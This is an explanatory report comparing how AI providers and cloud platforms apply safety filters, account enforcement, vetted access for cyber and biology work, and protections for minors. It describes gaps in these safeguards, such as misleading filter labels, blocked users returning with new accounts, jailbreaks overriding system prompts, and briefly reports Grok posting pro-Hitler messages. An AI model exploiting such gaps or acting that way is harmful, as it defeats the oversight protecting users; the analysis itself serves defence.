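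Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that run while the model answers, as well as monitoring and account enforcement after the model's launch in October. The adjustable filters are therefore only some of the safeguards Google can apply to a model.

In the Gemini app, Google sets the rules itself. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* states that Gemini should not produce, for example, instructions for suicide, though Google presents its rules as aspirations. Google's (2026) update on its responsibility work describes safety filters and "conditional system instructions" that steer its models away from harmful answers. For young users, *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes a classifier that can trigger either a block or a safer response. The API's adjustable filters trigger neither at their default setting, so an operator that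 leaves them there has to write its own instructions if it wants its product to behave like the app.

### Microsoft's filters are on unless it agrees to remove them

Microsoft, by contrast, turns filters on by default for the text models it sells directly, including OpenAI's. It calls a set of filters and other controls a "guardrail". The default guardrail blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above, in both prompts and answers. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for protected text and code.

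Any customer can change the severity thresholds, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft considers requests only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, which can exclude small companies. In December 2025, Microsoft said that no one could become a managed customer at that time.

Microsoft's older portal was less strict. It let customers turn off filtering on individual endpoints for some models in the catalogue, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Those models also ran unfiltered if customers called them through an API other than the one with built-in filtering. A company with an old deployment should check whether filtering is on.

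Customers can misconfigure the filters even in the new portal. Microsoft's guide to guardrails labels the Low setting "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which is the wrong way round. By Microsoft's own definitions, Low flags everything from low severity upwards, while High flags only the most severe content. An administrator who trusted the labels and chose High for a children's homework tool would get the loosest setting short of Off.

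An agent's guardrail also replaces its model's guardrail completely. If a bank puts strict filters on a model and one of its teams builds an agent with loose ones, the agent's users get the loose ones. Microsoft lets organisations require minimum controls on all their model deployments. The bank should test whether those minimum controls also apply to its agents.

The request for code to break into the hospital's login system would probably pass Microsoft's default filters. It contains no hatred, sex, violence or self-harm, and the jailbreak check would flag it only if the extortionist had disguised it. So on Azure, Astra's trained refusals and Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring matter more against hacking than these filters do.

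Foundry offers one control, Task Adherence, that partly resembles OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra. Microsoft says it looks for tool calls that don't fit the user's request. The control is in preview and isn't among the default filters. Microsoft's guardrails for agents cover only agents built in Foundry Agent Service, so a hospital that runs its agent elsewhere can't rely on them.

The default filters cover the models Microsoft sells itself. Microsoft classes partner models as "Non-Microsoft Products". Claude, which Anthropic runs, is presumably outside the default filters too, even when the customer chooses Azure hosting. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's own safety systems flag content there for Anthropic to review. A company that uses both Astra and Claude through Foundry therefore can't assume its hate-speech settings apply to both.

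### Bedrock's filters start with the customer

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes tools that customers configure for their own applications, in addition to any protection the model already has. The filters cover hate speech, insults, sex, violence, misconduct and attacks such as jailbreaks. Customers can also forbid a topic by describing it in plain language. For example, a bank could block its assistant from discussing investment advice.

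Bedrock's misconduct filter covers criminal activity, so a customer who has turned it on is more likely to catch the hospital request than an Azure customer with only the default filters. A Bedrock customer without a guardrail relies on the model's refusals and AWS's abuse detection.

AWS advertises that Guardrails helps customers block up to 88% of harmful text and image content, which would still let through about one harmful item in eight. Guardrails also works on models hosted elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's. A company that uses models through several providers can therefore apply the same filter to all of them, which may be the simplest way to even out differences between the providers' defaults.

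| Route | Default for everyday harms in text | Who can turn the filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | They start off, and any operator can turn them on |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | They start off, and any customer can turn them on |
| Microsoft Foundry, models Microsoft sells | Blocks medium severity and above | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
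| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail until the customer sets one up | The customer |

### Checks for child abuse images on other companies' models

Cloud companies also run a check that is separate from the customer's filter settings. AWS automatically looks for apparent child sexual abuse in images that customers send to Bedrock or generate there. It may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports.

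Google Cloud runs a safety classifier on requests to all the Claude models it hosts. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that this classifier is separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models. It checks only the images in a request, not the model's output. Leaving the output unchecked probably matters little in practice, because Claude answers mainly in text. The classifier would not catch a written description of abuse, so stopping one depends on Claude's training and Anthropic's filters.

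Bedrock reports a block as an error, but Google Cloud returns a success code with a notice that it blocked the content. An operator whose software checks only for error codes could mistake the block for an empty answer and never learn that someone had uploaded such an image.

### Microsoft's extra conditions for Grok

A cloud company can be more cautious about a model than its developer. Shortly before xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, its Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that the posts caused considerable concern at Microsoft, which spent July attacking the new model to find its weaknesses. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's models on Azure as soon as they launch, but it didn't bring Grok 4 to Foundry until September.

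Microsoft has since made its conditions stricter. Its *Grok 4* (2025) called the model "less aligned" than others it sold directly and said customers "should" use a system prompt with safety instructions and Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind Foundry's filters. Microsoft requires both for later versions. The catalogue page for one of them, *grok-4.3*, describes the model as "less safe" than the other models, with significantly higher jailbreak success rates, and warns that the required safeguards will probably not remove all the risks. *grok-4-20-reasoning* has the same warning and requirement for Grok 4.20, which is already in general release.

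Microsoft also runs its copy of Grok 4.1 with a safety prompt that customers can't disable, according to Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog. This is harder to evade than a rule telling customers to write their own safety prompt. But a prompt only instructs the model, which may ignore it after a successful jailbreak.

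Azure may not be stricter than xAI's API in every respect. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) notes that xAI ran that model on its own API with a fixed safety prompt and input filters. Microsoft's prompt may therefore partly replace protection that xAI provides through its API. Microsoft more clearly adds protection by publishing a warning and requiring customers to use Content Safety.

Amazon sells Grok without a comparable warning. AWS's Bedrock page *Grok 4.6* covers prices, regions and technical limits for the version launched in August 2026, and does not require a guardrail. Grok 4.6 may be safer than the versions Microsoft criticised, and AWS may have tested it without publishing the results. Still, a customer comparing the two clouds would learn about Grok's weaknesses from Microsoft and could wrongly blame Azure for them.

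### Images and video

Providers add other checks for images because a fake photograph can do harm that text can't. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default screens prompts to its image models for deceptive images of political candidates and for depictions of public figures or characters owned by film studios. It also adds content credentials, a record attached to the file that identifies the image as AI-generated.

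Google Cloud automatically attaches signed credentials to images from Gemini 3 Pro Image under the C2PA industry standard, but warns that software that doesn't support the standard can damage them. On API and cloud platforms, the operator's software receives the image before the end user does. If that software loses the credentials while resizing or converting the file, the end user gets an unlabelled image.

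Image filter settings can also differ within one platform. Microsoft blocks images rated medium severity or higher in the Azure OpenAI service, but for image models in its classic catalogue, blocking started at low severity. Microsoft rates nudity in artwork as low severity, so an art-history site's nude painting could pass the Azure OpenAI filter but be blocked in the classic catalogue.

Gemini's text filters are set to Off by default, but Google Cloud has used safety filters on both the prompts and the starting images that customers give its Veo video model. When a filter rejects a request, the customer receives a support code that identifies the type of harm.

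### Who needs looser filters, and who needs the default

Content moderators have the clearest reason to turn filters off. A forum that uses Gemini to sort abusive posts has to send it those posts, and may want the answer to quote the worst line. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* tells such customers to switch off the built-in filters so they don't interfere. A moderator might prefer to see the filters' scores without any blocking, but Google Cloud restricts the setting that allows this, and the Off setting returns no scores.

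Other customers only need a higher threshold. Google gives the example of a video game whose dialogue needs more dangerous content than usual. Under Microsoft's definitions, general medical discussion counts as safe and a novel in which a character plans suicide counts as low severity, so both already pass at the default setting.

But Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium severity, even when the writer doesn't endorse it, and gives pictures of autopsies the same rating. The default filters could therefore block material for a history teacher or a pathology course. A client telling a counselling service that they want to die also counts as medium, so the client could get an error message, which is a terrible reply. All three customers could raise the relevant threshold to High without Microsoft's approval.

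Filters are also poorly suited to enforcing a company's particular rules. An operator can use a system prompt to tell the model to avoid politics or to discuss drugs only with clinicians, but filter sliders can't be set to do this. Google Cloud recommends using both system prompts and filters, because a model may ignore its instructions and a filter that works independently of the model is more robust against jailbreaks.

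The main argument for protective defaults is that some operators never open the settings. These operators are probably the least likely to have tested their product for abuse, and their end users cannot choose the settings. An operator sees errors when a default is too strict and can loosen it, but may not find out that a default is too loose until an end user has seen something harmful.

Like Auto-review, a filter adds less protection when the model is better trained, but it still blocks about as many harmless answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 80% of harmful answers. If the model wrongly answers 300 of every 1,000 harmful requests, the filter prevents 240 harmful answers. If a better-trained model wrongly answers only 20, the filter prevents 16.

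This supports Google's decision to rely less on filters as its models improve, and Microsoft's decision to require them for Grok. It is weaker support for using the Off setting on a public chatbot, where attackers will look for requests that the model still gets wrong. Google cites the model's safety to justify its default, but doesn't tell developers how many harmful answers the filters would still have caught.

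## Account enforcement and vetted access to the same model

Content filters treat the same text the same way no matter who sends it. To help a hospital's security tester but stop an extortionist who sends the same request, a provider has to know something about the sender. How much it knows depends on whether the sender uses a consumer app, a developer API or a cloud platform.

ChatGPT accounts have a history that OpenAI can review. If an account passes a risk threshold for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may review it in more depth, usually with software and sometimes with staff. It can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove access to the riskiest abilities, or suspend or ban the user. It can also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a less restricted configuration of a model. OpenAI calls account enforcement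 "a coarse tool", because some of the activity it flags is valuable defensive work.

On the API, OpenAI's customer is the operator, so the operator's account is the one it can act against. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the extortionist is one of 20,000 people using a coding assistant, OpenAI sees one customer sending some alarming requests, and cutting that customer off would also stop the other 19,999 users.

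### A code for each end user

An operator can reduce that risk by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, with every request. OpenAI suggests making the code by hashing an email address or user number, which converts it into the same string of characters each time without showing the original. OpenAI can then build a record of one end user without being told who they are.

If that user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the code. In biology and chemistry, the block applies to all future requests, and OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual code. Under its cyber rules, OpenAI suspends users only temporarily, after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, and customers can ask for access to be restored sooner.

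OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. If an organisation doesn't send them, OpenAI can temporarily suspend the whole organisation over one user's suspicious cyber activity. The operator of a public chatbot therefore has a much stronger reason to send them than a company whose only users are six of its own engineers.

A blocked person may open a new account with the operator and get a new code. OpenAI asks operators to prevent this, but it doesn't control their sign-up pages. An operator that lets anyone join with a throwaway email address will find it hard to keep blocked people out, while a hospital that issues accounts only to its staff should find it easy.

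The codes also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions. An operator that offers both text and voice has to send the same code separately for each. If it created a new code for every session, each session would look to OpenAI like a different user with a short and fairly innocent history. Two operators may use different codes for the same person, so a block in one product wouldn't necessarily affect the extortionist in another.

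### What a cloud platform can tell the developer

Banning the extortionist from ChatGPT doesn't automatically ban them from a product built on Azure. OpenAI receives no prompts from Azure, and any code the operator attached would presumably go no further than Microsoft. Microsoft and AWS enforce their own rules against their own customers.

A cloud company could still help the developer confirm who a customer is without passing on any prompts. Anthropic has a way to do this for security teams that want fewer restrictions. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, a cloud customer applies to Anthropic directly and proves that it controls its cloud account. On AWS, the customer enters its account number and creates a role that Anthropic can check. On Google Cloud and Azure, it runs a command that Anthropic supplies. If Anthropic approves the application, the customer can turn on its level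 of access for that account in Anthropic's portal.

Sharing warnings about misuse is harder. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and says Bedrock doesn't yet support it. AWS says its own staff may review Fable traffic, so Anthropic presumably needs a different kind of review. For now, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join the programme. This is odd, because nobody stores these customers' text for review. But Anthropic has at least already judged them eligible for the exemption, which an unknown customer with a new AWS account would not have.

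Anthropic can also learn who the end users of other companies' products are. If a coding tool supports the programme, its users can follow an enrolment link, sign in to Anthropic's portal and apply. Anthropic then has the verified identity of a person or business, whereas a safety identifier would have given it only a code.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Trusted access deliberately applies different safeguards to the same model for different users. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, but its classifiers redirect requests for penetration testing or exploits to an Opus model. Approved users can get help with some of this work from Mythos, which is stronger than the Opus model.

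The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which also apply to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation.
- Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids or the networks that banks use to transfer money.

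All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The tiers on offer depend on the route:

| Route to Claude | Tiers available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app, Free plan | None | Not applicable |
| Claude app, Pro, Max and Ultra plans | Defense | The user passes an identity check |
| Claude API | All | An administrator assigns the tier to a workspace |
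| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All | The customer turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | All | The customer links its Azure subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | All | The customer has an exemption from data retention |

The hospital's tester would need Red Team Access to get an exploit from Claude. If the tester works for an outside firm, the firm also needs separate approval to use Claude for its clients. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the hospital receives only the finished report. Anthropic has begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

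The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a security team using Mythos still has the biology restrictions. The reverse is true for a drug developer approved through Anthropic's separate biology programme. "Mythos" therefore covers several configurations, and its test results may combine abilities that few customers have together. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws and 85.1% on a protein-design test. A customer approved only for cyber work shouldn't expect the protein-design score.

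Fable's published scores can also be misleading because some include work by an Opus model. When safeguards interrupted Fable 5.1 during Anthropic's benchmark tests, Anthropic usually had Opus finish the task, although on one computer-use test it scored the interruption as zero. The effect on scores can be small outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

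Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The hospital could use it to check its own login software, but its staff couldn't use it to ask Mythos for an exploit. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of unpatched flaws would still be useful to a thief.

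### Daybreak and the figures for Astra

OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams, called Daybreak or Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and needs separate approval.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports how often the models completed security tasks with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue:

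| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra can evidently write the exploits, since it completed 92% of those tasks with Blue. Its 2.4% score under standard safeguards therefore measures mostly what the safeguards stopped. Whether Astra writes exploits depends largely on the configuration, and a claim about "the model" that doesn't name the configuration omits the information that matters most to a security team or potential victims.

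With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in OpenAI's broadest test. OpenAI considers this consistent with its aim of allowing authorised defensive work while blocking other activity.

The results are less informative about Astra on Azure because OpenAI doesn't report the model's refusals separately from blocks by its own classifiers. If the classifiers account for much of the difference between 2.4% and 92%, Astra could complete more exploit tasks without them than the standard result suggests. Microsoft's default filters don't target hacking, so an Azure customer can't assume that they would block what OpenAI's classifiers block.

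The figures also don't describe what Blue customers get today. In late November, OpenAI stated that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and has reduced refusals only under Red. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was starting with "full production cyber safeguards", so Blue customers may never have had the configuration that scored 92%. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

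A Blue customer who wants to test an exploit may therefore get more help from a less capable model, because Blue does reduce refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The tier's measured effect doesn't quite match its stated purpose. When OpenAI launched the two tiers, the trade publication SiliconANGLE reported that Blue did not support checking whether a new vulnerability could be exploited, and that Red was the tier for this work. In Astra's system card, however, OpenAI presents this check as a benefit of Blue. A company should follow the terms of its own approval, since a model may complete work that the approval doesn't cover.

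Red customers can also apply for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. Because it is a separate model, its results don't show how Astra would perform with fewer safeguards.

### What an approval covers

Approval for Blue covers only the authorised person or service, using a particular model and product in a particular workspace or API project. If OpenAI approves a bank's security team to use GPT-6 Sol in Codex, the bank's customer-service chatbot keeps its standard safeguards, even when it runs on the same model. The team's own API project also keeps them until OpenAI approves that project and the bank turns on Daybreak for it.

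OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company gets access. An outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible. Daybreak is off by default. An administrator turns it on for selected projects or users, and people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT must also turn it on themselves before making a request. These steps make it less likely that an employee gets a less restricted model by accident.

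Approved accounts are also good targets for thieves, who could use them to get help that a new account would be refused. OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Blue to use a physical security key. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys for Defense Access from December 15, 2026, because a thief could keep using a stolen key for months.

Switching models can change the safeguards even when the operator's approval stays the same. With earlier models on OpenAI's Responses API, a request that doesn't name an access level gets the highest one available to the project. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards. The newer default is safer, but a security team that upgrades without changing its code may see refusals and wrongly blame the new model.

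On Bedrock, OpenAI gives the vetted versions separate names. It lists GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red and a Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no version of Astra with reduced refusals. Customers who buy through AWS still need OpenAI's approval. The separate names make it easier for an AWS administrator to see which applications use a less restricted version.

OpenAI forbids customers from passing Daybreak on to their own users, so the tester can't get reduced refusals through a coding assistant just because the assistant's maker has approval. The rules are less clear for an outside testing firm. OpenAI's overview allows work on systems that a customer has explicit permission to test, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A firm hired by the hospital seems to fit both descriptions, so it should ask OpenAI before it starts.

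### Access for biologists

Biologists face a similar problem, because the methods for studying a dangerous virus overlap with those for misusing it. For most users, OpenAI's monitors restrict help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organisations get some of this help from its ordinary models for legitimate work, depending on the institution and the project. OpenAI still monitors these organisations and blocks the most dangerous requests.

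The system card has no before-and-after completion rates for this programme like those for Daybreak, so a laboratory can't tell from the card how many of its refused questions the model would answer after approval. SecureBio's refusal results came from a safeguarded configuration and may not apply to an approved laboratory.

Anthropic offers biologists Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable has blocked fewer elementary biology and medical questions since the August update, but Anthropic said in August that it would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries. Approved researchers get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, and Mythos's other safeguards stay on. In early September, Anthropic, working with the US government, had enrolled only the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

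These restrictions also apply on the cloud platforms. On its *Claude Mythos 5* page for Bedrock customers, AWS says access is limited because work in cybersecurity and the life sciences can be dual-use. Even a drug company with a large AWS contract needs approval to use the model.

### Governments as gatekeepers and customers

The US government has helped decide who gets access to Mythos. Anthropic worked with the government to release Mythos 5 first to a small group of organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5, with government approval, to a set of US organisations before it brought Fable 5 back for the public. Presumably Mythos 5, the less restricted configuration, could return first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

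When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, only a set of US organisations could use it. A hospital abroad could use Fable, but had to wait for the stronger cyber help however good its security team was. Anthropic still works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. OpenAI says it is also taking steps to restrict Daybreak for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions, but doesn't name either in Astra's system card.

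Under Anthropic's published rules, a government red team can apply for Red Team Access if it names its team and leader, confirms that someone with authority over the target system approves each test, and provides evidence of its experience. It faces the same prohibitions in this tier as a private testing firm.

Much less is public about other government work. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose the model's abilities. By December, the page no longer included that explanation. Neither Anthropic's page nor OpenAI's Daybreak guides specify which safeguards apply when a defence ministry or intelligence agency uses a model under its own contract. The published refusal rates for Fable and standard Astra are therefore a poor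 guide to how such an agency's copy would behave.

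## Protections for minors

A company that wants to protect children first has to work out which of its users are children. Unlike security testers, who can prove who they are to get a less restricted model, children have no reason to prove their age, because doing so would get them a more restricted one.

OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers than for adults on eating disorders and several other subjects, and trained Astra to apply them. If a 14-year-old asks Astra in ChatGPT how to lose five kilos in a week, OpenAI can use the account's history to estimate the user's age. When the same question comes through a homework app built on the API, it arrives from the operator's server, and its wording doesn't reveal the user's age.

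### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and the company began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, the process works like this:

1. A prediction system looks at signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.
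2. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account into a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up.
3. If the account had been in the adult version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can do so with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona, the firm that also checks businesses for Daybreak, handles this step.
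4. Persona tells OpenAI the result and deletes the image within seven days. If the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age.

OpenAI concedes that the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rate on the help page. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 accounts belonged to teenagers, and the system caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of adults, it would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version. A third of the accounts there would belong to adults, and ten teenagers would keep the adult version.

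The 45 adults who were wrongly restricted have a reason to complain and a way to correct the mistake, but the ten teenagers who were missed have neither and may be happy with the result. Complaints therefore give OpenAI much more information about adults it has wrongly restricted than about teenagers it has missed.

OpenAI can miss fewer teenagers by applying teen protections to more users whose age is uncertain. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI promised to default to the teen version whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age. Its current help page describes only accounts that the system predicts may belong to a minor, and doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger the protections.

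Some errors are hard to avoid with any threshold. A new account has little history from which to predict age. A teenager who borrows a parent's verified account will get the adult version, because OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once it is verified. An adult who is active at the same hours as teenagers and asks about homework, such as a teacher, might be mistaken for a teenager.

Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that Google was testing a similar system in the US, which estimates age from search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account. Both companies need a record of a person's behaviour to estimate age, and an operator with a new app doesn't have one.

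### What is in the model and what ChatGPT adds

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and treat them neither as small children nor as adults.

OpenAI built protections for minors into Astra during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. When Astra has information that a user is probably under 18, it should refuse romantic roleplay, avoid encouraging dangerous challenges and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Some of the training applies to users of any age. For example, Astra shouldn't encourage anyone to depend on it exclusively, including adults whose age nobody has checked.

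The ChatGPT app adds protections that the model alone can't provide. The teen version reduces content such as graphic violence and unhealthy dieting, and the app suggests breaks during long sessions. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, teenagers currently see no ads on any plan.

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's by email invitation. When OpenAI announced these controls in September 2025, it said parents would be able to influence how ChatGPT responds and turn off features such as memory and chat history. Parents can't read the conversations. A teenager could presumably avoid these controls by opening a second account, and OpenAI would then have to rely on age prediction when it has the least information about the user.

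The 14-year-old in the homework app gets only the first of these protections from OpenAI, and only if the operator does its part:

| Protection | In ChatGPT | In an operator's product |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter answers for teenagers | Trained into Astra, and applied when OpenAI knows or predicts the user's age | Trained into Astra, but the operator has to supply the age |
| Age prediction and ID checks | OpenAI and Persona | The operator has to arrange them |
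| Extra limits on sensitive content | OpenAI | The operator has to add a filter |
| Break reminders | OpenAI | The operator has to build them |
| Parental controls | OpenAI, if a parent links the accounts | The operator has to build them |

### What the under-18 scores measure

OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than Sol in all six, with the largest improvements on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI chose hard cases, as it did in its main tests, so the scores don't describe ordinary use.

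The tests ran with the under-18 protections on, so they measure how Astra behaves after the system has identified the user as a teenager. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Astra handles 95% of hard cases well for teenagers who have been identified and 80% for those who haven't. If age prediction identifies 90% of teenagers, ChatGPT's figure for all teenagers is 93.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80). The homework app's figure is 80% if its operator never mentions age. OpenAI reports a score only for identified teenagers, so an operator can't tell how much worse Astra would perform if the age were left out.

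In its launch summary, OpenAI omits the condition and states that Astra applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently for users under 18". A school buying a tutor built on Astra could easily read this as a promise about its own pupils.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October 2026, even though ChatGPT has all these protections. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group tested the chatbot extensively and found failures in five key areas. This result is consistent with OpenAI's scores, which compare Astra with an older model, because a model can improve in every category and still fall short of a child-safety group's standards. Common Sense Media is hard to dismiss as a hostile critic, since it had advised OpenAI on teen-safety rules for developers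 earlier that year.

### Age limits in Claude, Gemini and Meta's app

Other developers set different minimum ages. In late 2025, Anthropic required users of the Claude app to be at least 18 and closed accounts that it confirmed belonged to minors. Because the app doesn't allow minors, it doesn't need a teen version, but Anthropic still has to find minors who sign up.

Google allowed teenagers to use the Gemini app, and in 2025 it began opening the app to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control service. Parents could turn Gemini off in Family Link. Meta let teenagers use its AI assistant, but in January 2026 it suspended their access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, while it prepared a new version with parental controls. These rules have changed often, so the current ones may differ.

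### Telling the model that a user is 14

ChatGPT's age prediction covers OpenAI's own consumer plans, so an operator has to find out its users' ages itself and pass them on. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for API developers, recommends safety identifiers, which don't indicate a user's age, and doesn't mention a separate field for age.

Alternatively, the homework app can state in its system prompt that the user is 14, or that all its users are between 11 and 16. Astra should then treat the user as known to be under 18. This should also work on Azure and Bedrock, because the behaviour is in the model's weights and the operator's prompt reaches the model on every route. But OpenAI doesn't explain what form the age signal took in its tests, so an operator would have to test on its own product whether a sentence in a prompt works as well as whatever ChatGPT sends.

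If the operator says nothing about users' ages, Astra can judge age only from the conversation. A mention of a year 9 teacher suggests that the user may be a minor, but a question about losing weight with no other context gives no indication of age, and Astra would probably answer it as it would for an adult. OpenAI could in principle estimate ages from the history attached to each safety identifier, except on Azure, where it receives no prompts, but it hasn't announced any such system.

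An operator that serves only children has the easiest task because it can state the same age range in every prompt. A general-purpose app with a few teenage users must either check every user's age or apply the teenage limits to everyone.

### Rules and tools for operators

OpenAI's central rule forbids operators to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said the rule applies to every developer on its API and that it monitors and enforces compliance. The rule does not forbid products made for minors.

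OpenAI's business terms add some duties. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, advises operators to check that their age verification and parental consent are adequate, and to keep the personal data of children under 13 out of the API. The maker of a talking toy for three-year-olds would struggle to keep that data out, because small children tell their toys their names. ConductAtlas also notes that the terms don't specify what kind of parental consent is enough.

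Google's written rules are stricter. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the Gemini API terms bar products aimed at under-18s, though toymakers use Gemini anyway. A 15-year-old could therefore be allowed to use Google's Gemini app but not another company's app for teenagers built on the same model. That makes some sense, because Google controls the protections in its own app but can't see what other companies have built.

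Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic keeps minors out of its own app, but since 2024 it has let operators build products for minors if they add safeguards and tell users they are dealing with an AI. The operator has to provide everything that OpenAI provides in ChatGPT for Teens, and Anthropic has no teen product for the operator to copy.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of written safety policies that operators can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier model that anyone can download. The classifier checks whether a piece of text breaks a policy supplied by the operator. Operators can use it to block answers in real time or to review old conversations. Because they run the classifier themselves, it works equally well alongside Claude on Bedrock or Gemini on Google Cloud.

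The first release covered six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

The homework app could use the third policy to detect talk of a crash diet. But the list has no separate policy for self-harm or emotional reliance, two of the areas in which OpenAI tests Astra. Everyone.ai, an organisation that advised on the policies, wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which partly fills this gap. OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it doesn't reflect all of the company's internal safeguards, so an operator that adopts all six policies will still have less protection in place than ChatGPT does.

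OpenAI offers a Moderation API that checks text and images for harmful content. Its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and OpenAI warns that the service doesn't replace tools designed to detect images of child abuse. Operators that use Gemini can turn on Google's adjustable filters.

### The bear that OpenAI cut off

AI toys show what can happen when an operator's safeguards are weak. A typical toy sends the child's speech over the internet to a language model and reads the reply aloud. The child has no account with the model's developer and often can't read a warning.

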